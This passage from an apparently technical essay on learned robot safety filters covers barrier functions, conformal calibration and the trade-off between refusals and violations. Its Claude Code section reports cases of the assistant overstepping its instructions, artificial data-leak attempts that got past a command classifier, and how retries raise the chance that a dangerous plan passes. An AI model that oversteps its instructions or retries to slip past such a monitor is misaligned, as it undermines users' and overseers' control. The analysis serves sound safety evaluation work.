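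This calculation treats the learned constraint as the failure set. But Qadri and colleagues showed that, with ideal demonstrations, the learned constraint is already the backward reachable tube, which includes the states from which failure is unavoidable. The filter might therefore allow for stopping distance twice.

With exact calculations and unchanged dynamics, the repetition does no harm, because a path that avoids the failure set also avoids the tube. For the earlier car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the tube contains distances under 40 metres at 20 metres per second, and under 10 metres at 10 metres per second. If the car brakes fully from 40 metres, it has exactly 10 metres left when its speed has dropped to 10 metres per second, so it stays on the edge of the tube and the filter adds no further distance.

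The double counting occurs when the constraint leaves out part of the state. Suppose it depends only on distance, and every car in the data was travelling at 20 metres per second. The constraint then forbids distances under 40 metres at any speed. The filter requires that the car be able to stop before reaching that zone. Stopping takes another 40 metres, so the car starts braking 80 metres from the obstacle. Separate safety margins for the constraint, the safety value and the backup can add up in the same way.

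An engineer could avoid this by skipping the recoverability check and testing only whether the next state is in the learned set. That is safe only if the new car brakes at least as well as the demonstrators' cars.

### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

A filter that switches between the task policy and full braking makes abrupt corrections. A control barrier function allows gentler ones. It is a function $B(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set and negative outside it. In every state of the safe set, and slightly beyond its edge, some available action $u$ must satisfy

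$$\dot B(x,u)+\alpha\big(B(x)\big)\ge 0 ,$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes under that action, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. $B$ may fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. Under mild smoothness conditions, a system that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the inequality never leaves. The filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies it.

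Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second towards a round obstacle. Let $B$ be its distance from the obstacle's edge, and let $\alpha(B)=B$. At 2 metres from the edge, the inequality allows an approach speed of up to 2 metres per second, so the filter changes nothing. At half a metre, it slows the robot to half a metre per second.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* trains a neural network to act as $B$. The method, ICL-CBF, requires demonstrations, the system's dynamics and a reference controller that does the task without regard for safety. It has four steps:

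1. Run the reference controller from random starting points, replacing any action that would break the current learned constraint.
2. Train the constraint network to give high scores to the states visited in these runs and low scores to the states the experts visited. Repeat both steps until the constraint settles.
3. Run the reference controller without a filter, and label each state it visits as unsafe if its score is above a cut-off.
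4. Train $B$ to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the inequality for the safe actions in the data.

The third step uses the learned constraint directly as the boundary of the set the system must not leave. This is consistent with the backward-reachable-tube result that the method relies on, and it avoids allowing for stopping distance twice.

The paper compares ICL-CBF with a barrier function trained on states with true safety labels. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that ended in a collision or an unsafe state and, after the slash, the percentage that reached the goal.

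| System | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that can stop at once | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car at constant speed | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

Because only the labels differ, the comparison separates errors in the learned constraint from errors in training $B$. The learned labels were nearly as good as the true ones for the first three systems, but for the quadrotor they raised the collision rate elevenfold. Part of that increase arises because, to save time, the first two steps use a coarse search for safe actions and $B$ is trained only once, at the end. Retraining $B$ in every round lowered the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3 per cent. Two earlier methods that learn barrier functions from demonstrations had collision rates of 66 and 75 per cent on the quadrotor.

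The results also depend heavily on the cut-off, which was 0.3 for the pendulum, 0.4 for the car and 0.6 for the other two. The paper suggests trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Counting collisions in those data requires a definition of a collision, which is easy to write for a quadrotor that must not hit the ground but hard to write for a rule such as "don't tailgate".

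The experts in these tests were artificial and deviated from the reference controller only when a barrier function required it, so the tests do not show how often the method would mislabel people's habits as prohibitions. Even with correct labels, a neural network satisfies the barrier inequality only approximately and may not satisfy it at all between training states, so the theorem that the system never leaves the safe set does not apply.

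### Inferring a constraint from another robot's filter

ICL-CBF needs dozens of demonstrations because it compares whole trajectories. One observation can be enough if the observer knows what the other agent would have done without its safety filter. *Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this to let one robot learn about obstacles that only its partner knows about.

Each robot's filter makes the smallest correction to its planned action that satisfies a discrete version of the barrier inequality:

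$$h(s_{t+1},\theta)\ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(s_t,\theta),\qquad h(s,\theta)=\|s-\theta\|^2-r^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the robot's position, $\theta$ the unknown centre of a round obstacle, $r$ its radius, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the robot may approach. If the robot can accelerate equally in every direction, the correction points directly away from the obstacle, so the observer can infer the obstacle's direction. The correction is the smallest that satisfies the inequality, so the inequality holds with equality and the observer can solve it for the distance.

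Suppose $r=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, and the corrected action moves the robot 1 metre straight towards the obstacle. Let $D$ be the robot's distance in metres from the obstacle's centre after this step. Then $D^2-1=0.5\,\big((D+1)^2-1\big)$. The only positive solution is $D\approx2.73$, so the observer has located the obstacle from one step.

The result depends on knowing the partner's filter. An observer who wrongly assumed $\gamma=0.25$ would place the centre 6.6 metres away. The observer must also know the partner's planned action, which it can work out because the robots share a goal and a planner. The method would be much harder to apply to human drivers, whose intended actions and caution are unknown. The observer also learns nothing about an obstacle that doesn't change the partner's action.

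Two robots carrying a piece of furniture must also keep a certain distance from each other, so a correction may have two causes. This leaves one more unknown than there are equations. Nguyen and colleagues solve this by preferring solutions close to an initial guess, and they prove that the search converges to the best compromise between fitting the equations and staying near the guess. That compromise need not match the true obstacle.

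The safety proof relies on a wide initial margin. The robots take turns acting on what they know, and the active robot keeps an extra distance from the obstacle equal to the maximum separation allowed between the robots. With an obstacle radius of 1 metre and a maximum separation of 2.2 metres, the active robot stays at least 3.2 metres from the obstacle's centre. Its partner therefore stays outside the obstacle even before inferring where the obstacle is. The proof also assumes that the robots can learn each other's constraints in one turn each, although a robot far from its obstacle may not need to correct its action during its turn.

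In 100 simulated trials with two or three obstacles each, the method found 90 per cent of the obstacles and averaged 0.1 collisions. A more general search for an obstacle that would reproduce the partner's action found 80 per cent, but it inferred an average of 7.4 obstacles that did not exist. When the partner's filter used a plain distance limit instead of the barrier inequality, the method found only 19 per cent and averaged 5.6 collisions. A distance limit changes the action only at the last moment, often after the other robot has collided.

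Nguyen and colleagues then tested the method on two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots joined by a rope. The rear robot had information about the obstacles, and the front one inferred them in time to walk around an object and through a gap between two walls. Motion-capture cameras tracked the robots, and each had direct access to the other's corrected actions, so the tests do not show how well the method works with noisy observations.

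### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A robot that works from camera images rarely has exact equations for its dynamics. It can instead use a world model, a neural network that compresses images into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how each action will change that state. These predictions can go badly wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a model trained without examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. The model predicted that a car entering the region would jump to a safe place, so a filter using this model would have allowed the car to drive in.

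Their filter, UNISafe, trains 5 or 10 small networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree. The measure leaves out the randomness that each network expects and keeps only the differences between networks, which indicate a lack of data. If the disagreement $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, the filter treats the situation as a failure:

$$\tilde\ell=\min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

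where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. UNISafe then computes the safety value with $\tilde\ell$ in place of $\ell$, so it also avoids situations from which the robot could no longer stay on familiar ground. If the networks disagree too much even about the backup action, the robot halts and asks for human help.

In the first test, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 simulated car trajectories that never entered the forbidden strips on two sides of the area. UNISafe correctly classified 95 per cent of the unsafe states and 93 per cent of the safe ones. Raising the threshold $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43 per cent. The unfamiliar states were nearly the same as the forbidden ones in this test because the data covered most of the allowed space. They can differ widely when the data leave out much of what is allowed, as with the drivers who never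 go below 30 metres.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows how often the arm failed over 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Failures |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Known failures only (LatentSafe) | 30% |
| Unfamiliar situations only, trained on successful runs | 28% |
| Both (UNISafe) | 20% |

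Safe demonstrations contain only successful runs, so the third row comes closest to what a learner could achieve with them alone. Adding examples of failure reduced the failure rate much further. Two methods that made the safety values more pessimistic without measuring disagreement failed in 33 and 41 per cent of runs. UNISafe also overrode the task policy far more often than LatentSafe did.

The researchers also built a filter for a real arm playing Jenga, using 720 recorded attempts, 90 of them failures. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse, fewer failed with UNISafe than with LatentSafe. In another test, the arm continued when the target block had a new colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

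UNISafe measures uncertainty about what will happen next, not about whether the outcome is allowed. If a learned constraint wrongly permits a state that often occurs in the data, the networks' predictions of the transition to that state agree, and the filter allows the action. Seo and colleagues also warn that predictions can be wrong in familiar situations. They choose the threshold $\epsilon$ so that, with 95 per cent probability in the two simulated tasks, uncertainty stays below it for at least 95 per cent of the steps in a new familiar trajectory. This limits false alarms but gives no bound on missed hazards, because the calibration set contains only familiar trajectories.

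### Calibrating the filter on known hazards

Bounding how many hazards a filter misses requires examples of hazards. Mootz and colleagues use conformal calibration, which turns any danger score into a filter with a known error rate. A hazard here is an action after which the backup can no longer prevent a failure.

1. Fix the scoring network, so that a higher score means more danger.
2. Collect $n$ hazards that played no part in its training, and rank their scores from lowest to highest.
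3. Choose the tolerated error $\delta$, and compute $k=\lfloor\delta(n+1)\rfloor$, which is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.
4. Set the threshold to the $k$-th lowest score, and refuse every action that scores at least that much.

A new hazard then passes with probability at most $\delta$. The proof only requires the $n+1$ hazards to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new hazard's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It passes only if its score is among the $k$ lowest, which happens with probability at most $k/(n+1)\le\delta$. This bound holds even if the scoring network is poor, but the filter will then usually refuse more safe actions.

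For $\delta=0.01$, the calculation requires at least 99 hazards. With 98, $k$ rounds down to zero, and the only threshold that meets the guarantee refuses every action. With exactly 99, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, so a single odd or mislabelled hazard can make the filter refuse almost every action.

Safe demonstrations contain no hazards, so the hazards used for calibration must come from elsewhere. Mootz and colleagues collected them by taking random actions in a simulator, where about 17 per cent of the recorded actions were hazards. A simulator can label hazards only if someone has already specified the failure set. If the learned constraint supplied the labels instead, its mistakes would carry over into the calibration. Suppose it overlooks 10 per cent of the true hazards. Those never enter the calibration set, and the filter may pass all of them. With $\delta=0.01$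 for the rest, the true error rate could be as high as 10.9 per cent. The missing labels have to come from people who know the rule, or from tests that deliberately break it where this does no harm.

The bound is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 hazards in the calibration set, about 37 per cent of sets give a filter that passes more than 1 per cent of new hazards, and 14 per cent give one that passes more than 2 per cent. With 999 hazards, fewer than 1 per cent of sets give a filter that passes more than 2 per cent of new hazards.

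### When the premises fail

Exchangeability fails when the policy changes. Suppose 99 per cent of the hazards in the calibration set are of a kind the filter always catches, and 1 per cent are of a kind it always misses. The filter then misses 1 per cent of hazards, which meets its guarantee. If actions that lead to the second kind save time, a new policy may take them so often that half of its hazards are of that kind, and the filter then misses 50 per cent. Training a policy together with the filter makes this more likely, because optimisation tends to steer the policy towards the filter's errors. Mootz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers random actions like those in their data, and they leave the actions a planner proposes to future work.

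Even without such a change, the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of hazard. In their simulated maze, a rolling ball had to avoid the walls and a block that was visible only in the camera image. At $\delta=0.02$, a filter that used the world model's latent state let through 1.8 per cent of all hazards but 15.3 per cent of those caused by the block, which the latent state omitted. In 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, this filter always made the same decision in both, although the action was safe in one and a hazard in the other. A filter with its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels, let through 2.9 per cent of the block hazards.

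Risk also accumulates over many steps, as it did in the explosion game. With an independent 1 per cent risk per step, the probability of at least one failure in 100 steps is $1-0.99^{100}\approx0.63$. The risk is lower if the policy seldom proposes hazards, because $\delta$ applies only to those. If 17 per cent of proposals are hazards, the risk is 0.17 per cent per step and about 16 per cent over 100 steps. But the theorem doesn't limit how often a policy will propose a hazard. Without an assumption about that frequency, a total risk of 5 per cent over 100 steps would require $\delta=0.0005$ and at least 1,999 labelled hazards, and exchangeability would have to hold at every step.

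Mootz and colleagues also tested the filters with a planner, in episodes of up to 60 actions. Without a filter, 37 per cent of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11 per cent with it hitting the block. The filter with its own encoder reduced these figures to 6 and 1 per cent, but the 2 per cent setting did not keep failures below 2 per cent of episodes.

### Adjusting the threshold during operation

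Successive states in a trajectory depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, therefore keep adjusting the threshold while the system runs. Their method, ACoFi, learns from its own prediction errors:

1. The filter predicts the safety value of an action and subtracts an allowance based on past errors.
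2. If the result is too low, the backup acts. Otherwise, the task policy does.
3. At the next step, the filter recomputes the value from the new observation. It counts an error if the new value is below the prediction by more than the allowance.
4. It updates the tolerated error rate $\alpha_t$, which sets the next allowance, by the rule $\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t)$.

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and makes the filter more cautious, while each accurate prediction raises it by 0.01. If $\alpha_t$ gets close to zero, the backup takes over.

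The theorem guarantees that the share of errors in a run is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.2, this term is at most 0.017 after 1,000 steps. The guarantee doesn't require exchangeable data or a fixed policy, but it doesn't bound the risk of any single decision. For example, a run with 800 accurate predictions followed by 200 errors meets a target of 20 per cent. The update rule does little to prevent this, since the accurate predictions raise $\alpha_t$ by 8 and it takes 200 errors to bring $\alpha_t$ back down.

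Huriot and colleagues conclude that the task policy's actions keep the safety value above its limit at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. This does not quite follow, because the theorem's error rate is taken over all steps, including those where the backup acts. If the target error rate $\alpha$ is 20 per cent and the backup acts half the time without error, up to 40 per cent of the task policy's steps could be errors.

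In practice, ACoFi did better than its bound. In a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the learned safety value was negative on 287 steps without a filter and on 140 with a fixed threshold. With ACoFi it was negative on 54 steps at a target of 50 per cent and on 20 at a target of 10 per cent. In a simpler task, the researchers randomly disturbed a car's speed and steering, which they had not done when training the filter. The number of low-value steps per run was 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. These counts are based on the learned safety value, not on collisions.

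ACoFi makes a filter more cautious when its predictions turn out too optimistic compared with its own later estimates, but an error in the learned constraint affects both. If the constraint omits an obstacle, the predicted and recomputed values can both stay high until the car hits it, so the filter counts no error and does not become more cautious. The experiments did not test this case because they used the simulator's distance to the nearest obstacle. Huriot and colleagues also do not assume that the backup is safe, only that it is the safest policy available under the learned value.

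## How much caution costs: refusals against violations

Conformal calibration can hold any filter to a chosen rate of missed hazards, but it doesn't limit how many safe actions the filter refuses. In the simulated maze with the rolling ball, two filters each missed about 2 per cent of hazards, but one refused 30 per cent of the safe actions and the other refused 16 per cent.

### The refusal-violation curve

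Let $\sigma$ be the filter's danger score for a proposed action and $\tau$ the threshold at which it refuses. Every action that is not a hazard counts as safe. Each threshold then gives one pair of error rates:

$$M(\tau)=P(\sigma<\tau\mid\text{hazard}),\qquad F(\tau)=P(\sigma\ge\tau\mid\text{safe}).$$

$M$ is the share of hazards that the filter lets through, and $F$ is the share of safe actions that it refuses. Each threshold $\tau$ gives a pair $(M, F)$, and these pairs form a curve. Lowering $\tau$ can only reduce $M$ and raise $F$. Measuring the curve, like calibrating the filter, requires labels from the true constraint.

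Mootz and colleagues measured several points on such curves. The table shows the percentage of safe actions refused at four tolerated miss rates. Each row represents a filter that bases its decisions on different information.

| Information used | 0.2% missed | 1% missed | 2% missed | 20% missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and speed only | 84.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 | 8.2 |
| World model's latent state | 66.8 | 40.2 | 30.2 | 4.1 |
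| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 64.3 | 42.7 | 31.8 | 4.2 |
| Separate image encoder trained only on safety labels | 28.0 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 4.4 |
| Full simulator state | 60.0 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 5.0 |

Changing the threshold moves a filter along its row. Moving to a better row takes better data, a better representation or a better classifier.

The number of needless refusals for each extra hazard caught rises along each row. When hazards make up 17 per cent of the actions, reducing the share of hazards missed from 20 to 2 per cent with the world model's latent state adds about 7 needless refusals for each extra hazard caught. Reducing it from 2 to 0.2 per cent adds about 100 with the latent state and about 33 with the separate encoder.

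The last row is surprising, because the full state contains everything needed to separate safe actions from hazards. Its classifier evidently didn't learn to use all of that information. The training labels also omitted collisions during the action itself, counting only those during the braking that followed. Calibration on correct labels still kept the miss rate near its target, but the omission may have added needless refusals in every row.

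Comparing rules at a single threshold can make one look better when it is only at a different point on the same curve of refusals against violations. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared three rules for keeping a robot's payload out of danger near battery terminals. The rules differed markedly at small fixed margins, but their curves were similar when each was compared over its full range of margins. If one rule's curve lies below another's everywhere, that rule is better however serious each type of error is, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains for medical tests. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how serious a violation is relative to a refusal.

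### The threshold that minimises expected loss

Let $B$ be the loss from a needless refusal, $H$ the loss from a violation, and $p$ the probability that the proposed action is a hazard. Allowing the action has an expected loss of $pH$, and refusing it has an expected loss of $(1-p)B$. Refusing is better when

$$pH>(1-p)B\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

If a violation is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the filter should refuse any action with more than a 1 per cent probability of harm. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same rule for a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient.

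The formula also gives how bad a violation must be, relative to a needless refusal, to justify a given confidence level. In the car example, the 90 per cent quantile of 28.8 metres minimises expected loss only if a violation is nine times as bad as a needless refusal. If a violation is 999 times as bad, the shortest permitted gap should be 29.99 metres.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns against using different baselines to measure losses. His example is a data set on bank loans that assigns a cost of 1 to rejecting a good customer and 0 to rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A filter's designer can make a similar mistake by ignoring the delay from refusing a dangerous action. If the backup delays the robot by a minute whether or not the action was dangerous, $H$ should be the loss from the violation minus the loss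 from that minute.

Elkan also points out that costs can differ from case to case. For example, the loss from a fraudulent card payment depends on the amount. A single threshold is therefore right for all actions only if they all have the same ratio of $H$ to $B$.

The rule needs accurate probabilities, and these depend on how common hazards are. Elkan shows that if only this base rate changes, the probabilities can be corrected by scaling each action's odds of harm by the same factor as the overall odds of a hazard. For example, a classifier trained where 17 per cent of actions are hazards may give an action a 50 per cent probability of harm. If only 0.1 per cent of the deployed policy's proposals are hazards, the corrected probability is about 0.5 per cent, so a filter with a 1 per cent threshold should allow the action. The correction assumes that the kinds of hazard stay the same, but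 a new policy can easily change them.

When a classifier ranks actions well but its probabilities are unreliable, an engineer can choose the threshold by testing different values on labelled data. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) does this for a robot that either acts on its prediction or defers to a fallback. As the penalty for an error rose from half to 20 times the penalty for deferring, the best limit on uncertainty fell from 1.0, which accepts every prediction, to 0.236.

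### Harms without a price

Some people would reject any finite $H$ for a death. As $H$ grows, the threshold $B/(B+H)$ approaches zero, so in the limit the filter refuses every action with any probability of harm. In the car example, this again gives the guaranteed-safe minimum of 30 metres. But if the learner assigns every action some probability of harm, the filter refuses them all.

The backup can also cause harm. If it does so with probability $q$, and this harm is as bad as a violation, refusing has an expected loss of $(1-p)B+qH$. The threshold becomes

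$$p>\frac{B+qH}{B+H},$$

which approaches $q$ as $H$ grows. Even someone who puts no limit on $H$ should therefore allow an action that is less likely to cause harm than the backup.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals in one day, but sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests piled up, and the delayed responses added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points to the greater danger of hundreds of stopped cars blocking roads during an earthquake, flood or fire.

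The choice of backup also changes the curve. In the battery-recycling tests, a robot that retreated after a refusal completed substantially more tasks than one that held its position. Two methods that made the smallest possible correction could keep the payload close to the hazard, so they left much more danger, with no measurable gain in completed tasks.

When a harm has no agreed value, an engineer can also set a maximum miss rate and then minimise refusals, without naming $H$. The chosen rate still implies a value for $H$. Using the world model's latent state, an engineer who accepts a miss rate of 2 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent chooses not to make about 100 more needless refusals to stop one more hazard. One can object that a safety limit expresses a duty, not a value placed on harm. The ratio doesn't refute that view, but it shows the trade-off the limit makes.

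A designer can also ban a whole category of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can run commands on a user's computer, and in "auto mode" a classifier checks risky commands instead of asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", such as a ban on sending code or secrets to outsiders. To run a banned command, users have to leave auto mode or type it in themselves. The ban still depends on the classifier recognising that a command belongs to the category. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the system let through 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

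### When hazards are rare

Suppose a policy proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are hazards. A filter that misses 5 per cent of hazards and refuses 4 per cent of safe actions gives these results:

| | Allowed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hazards | 5 | 95 |
| 99,900 safe actions | 95,904 | 3,996 |

Of the 4,091 refusals, 3,996 (about 98 per cent) are needless. For half of the refusals to be justified at the same miss rate, the filter could refuse only about 0.1 per cent of safe actions.

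A threshold can be right even when a high share of refusals are needless. This filter prevents 95 violations but causes 3,996 needless refusals, so it is better than no filter if a violation is more than 42 times as bad as a needless refusal. If a violation is 999 times as bad, the best threshold is a 0.1 per cent probability of a violation, and 99.9 per cent of refusals right at that threshold are needless.

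The curve also gives the best threshold. If a share $\pi$ of the proposals are hazards, the average loss per action is $\pi H M+(1-\pi)BF$. *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that, at the optimum, the extra share of hazards caught per extra share of safe actions refused equals $(1-\pi)B/(\pi H)$. In the example with $H=1000B$, this ratio is almost exactly one, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it catches more than one extra percentage point of hazards for each extra percentage point of safe actions refused.

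Anthropic measured the trade-off between refusals and violations in Claude Code's auto mode, which screens commands in two stages. The first stage decides quickly and errs towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flags, and the system blocks a command only if both stages flag it. Anthropic tested them on 10,000 real commands from its employees and 52 real cases in which the assistant had overstepped its instructions. The first stage alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless commands and missed 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. Both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless commands and missed 17 per cent of dangerous ones.

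If 100 in 100,000 commands were dangerous, adding the second stage would prevent about 8,100 needless refusals and let through about 10 more dangerous commands. That would be worthwhile if a violation were less than about 780 times as bad as a needless refusal. But the full system's miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. We also can't tell from the two points whether the reasoning stage improved the trade-off curve, because neither point is better on both measures.

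Small refusal rates add up over a long task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) counts a false alarm if a monitor flags a safe sequence at any step. If errors are independent, refusing 4 per cent of safe actions interrupts 87 per cent of safe 50-step runs at least once, and refusing 0.4 per cent interrupts 18 per cent of them.

Engineers can therefore gain a lot by making each refusal less disruptive, which also justifies a stricter threshold. When auto mode blocks a command, the assistant usually needs only one retry, in which it looks for a safer method. But retries also give a dangerous plan more chances to get through. If the filter independently had a 17 per cent chance of missing each dangerous attempt, the chance that at least one of three would pass is 43 per cent. Auto mode limits such attempts by turning to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

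### Cases the filter cannot tell apart

If a filter receives the same information about a safe case and a hazard, it must allow both or refuse both, whatever its threshold. Mootz and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on needless refusals.

Some filters group similar latent states and actions into cells and make one decision per cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. If such a filter misses no hazard in the data, it must refuse every cell that contains one, including the safe actions there. The share of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the overlap, and equals the overlap if it refuses only those cells.

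Suppose there are three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards | Share of hazards in the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 30 | 2 | 6.25% |
| C | 10 | 8 | 44% |

The filter must refuse B and C to catch all 10 hazards, but these contain 40 of the 100 safe actions. If it allows B, it refuses only 10 per cent of the safe actions but lets through two hazards. Refusing B therefore causes 30 needless refusals and prevents two violations, so it is worthwhile only if $H$ is more than $15B$. The loss-minimising threshold gives the same answer, since $B/(B+15B)$ is 6.25 per cent, which is the share of hazards among the 32 actions in B.

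A better representation could split B into one cell with 28 safe actions and another with the other 2 and both hazards. The filter could then refuse every hazard while refusing only 12 per cent of the safe actions.

The bound depends on the size of the cells. With the separate encoder, the overlap fell from about 53 to 37 per cent when Mootz and colleagues increased the number of groups of latent states from 50 to 200. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero, but the filter would have no basis for classifying a new action. The overlap is therefore useful mainly for comparing representations with the same number of cells.

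The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that can make different decisions within a cell. For the world model's latent state, the overlap was 96 to 97 per cent, but the calibrated classifier refused only 30 per cent of safe actions. It was also allowed to miss 2 per cent of the hazards, whereas the bound assumes that none are missed.

The next table shows the overlap alongside results from the scene pairs and planner tests described earlier, with each filter at the 2 per cent setting. The second results column gives the share of the 600 pairs in which the filter both allowed the safe action and refused the hazard. The last two columns cover 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable. "Stopped" means the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything within 60 actions.

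| Information used by the filter | Overlap | Pairs separated | Goals reached | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | 72% | 0% |
| World model's latent state | 96–97% | 0% | 39% | 61% |
| Latent state also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 68% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 72% | 22% |
| Full simulator state | – | – | 74% | 22% |

The filter that used the world model's latent state refused both actions in 484 of the 600 pairs and allowed both in the other 116, so every pair produced either a needless refusal or a missed hazard. Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped.

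With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6 per cent of its episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1 per cent or less for the two filters that used the world model. Those two filters avoided walls partly by stopping the ball. The comparison covers a single maze and world model, with one training run for each of the two world-model designs, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

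### When operators switch the filter off

Over-restriction can cause violations if people respond by bypassing the filter. If operators bypass it for a share $u$ of the hazards, and it misses a share $M$ of the rest, the total share let through is $u+(1-u)M$. When $u$ exceeds 12.6 per cent, a strict filter that misses 5 per cent of hazards lets through more than a looser filter that misses 17 per cent but is never bypassed. The argument for loosening a filter therefore depends on how much people bypass it and whether they do so during dangerous work.

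Hospitals provide much of the evidence on excessive alarms. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites findings that 86 to 99.5 per cent of alarms from patient monitors are false. In a survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, 78 per cent agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately, though the survey measured opinion and didn't count disabled alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts and found mainly negative effects in 30, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. In some studies, staff had deliberately disabled alarms. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* notes that researchers don't agree on a definition of alarm fatigue, which makes the evidence hard to combine.

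*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the problem to designers who set alarm thresholds very low to avoid misses. Operators then see mostly false alarms and may respond more slowly or less often. But false alarms do not always have this effect. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite simulator studies in which drivers braked sooner with warnings than without, even when more than 20 per cent of the warnings were false. They also cite studies of police data in which collision warnings reduced crashes, although few such warnings in everyday driving precede a near-collision.

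Coding assistants are closer to the filters discussed here, since they ask for permission before acting. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that automatic approval by the user contributed to 80 of them. Some users had turned off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. The reports cover only sessions with an incident, so they can't show how much turning off prompts raised the risk. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

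Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. Of these testers, 13.6 per cent rejected the command, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

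That decline is consistent with fatigue, but testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on, so repeated prompts can't fully explain the misses. They were also working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison.

Developers may weaken a safety system because they expect false alarms. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described such a design in its report on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The car detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. After the pause, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because the strongest braking it was allowed to use could not prevent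 the collision.

The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the human operator, who was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the road. By the time the pause began, preventing the collision also required more braking than the system was permitted to use. But the design shows how fear of false alarms can lead designers to rely on a person who may not be paying attention.

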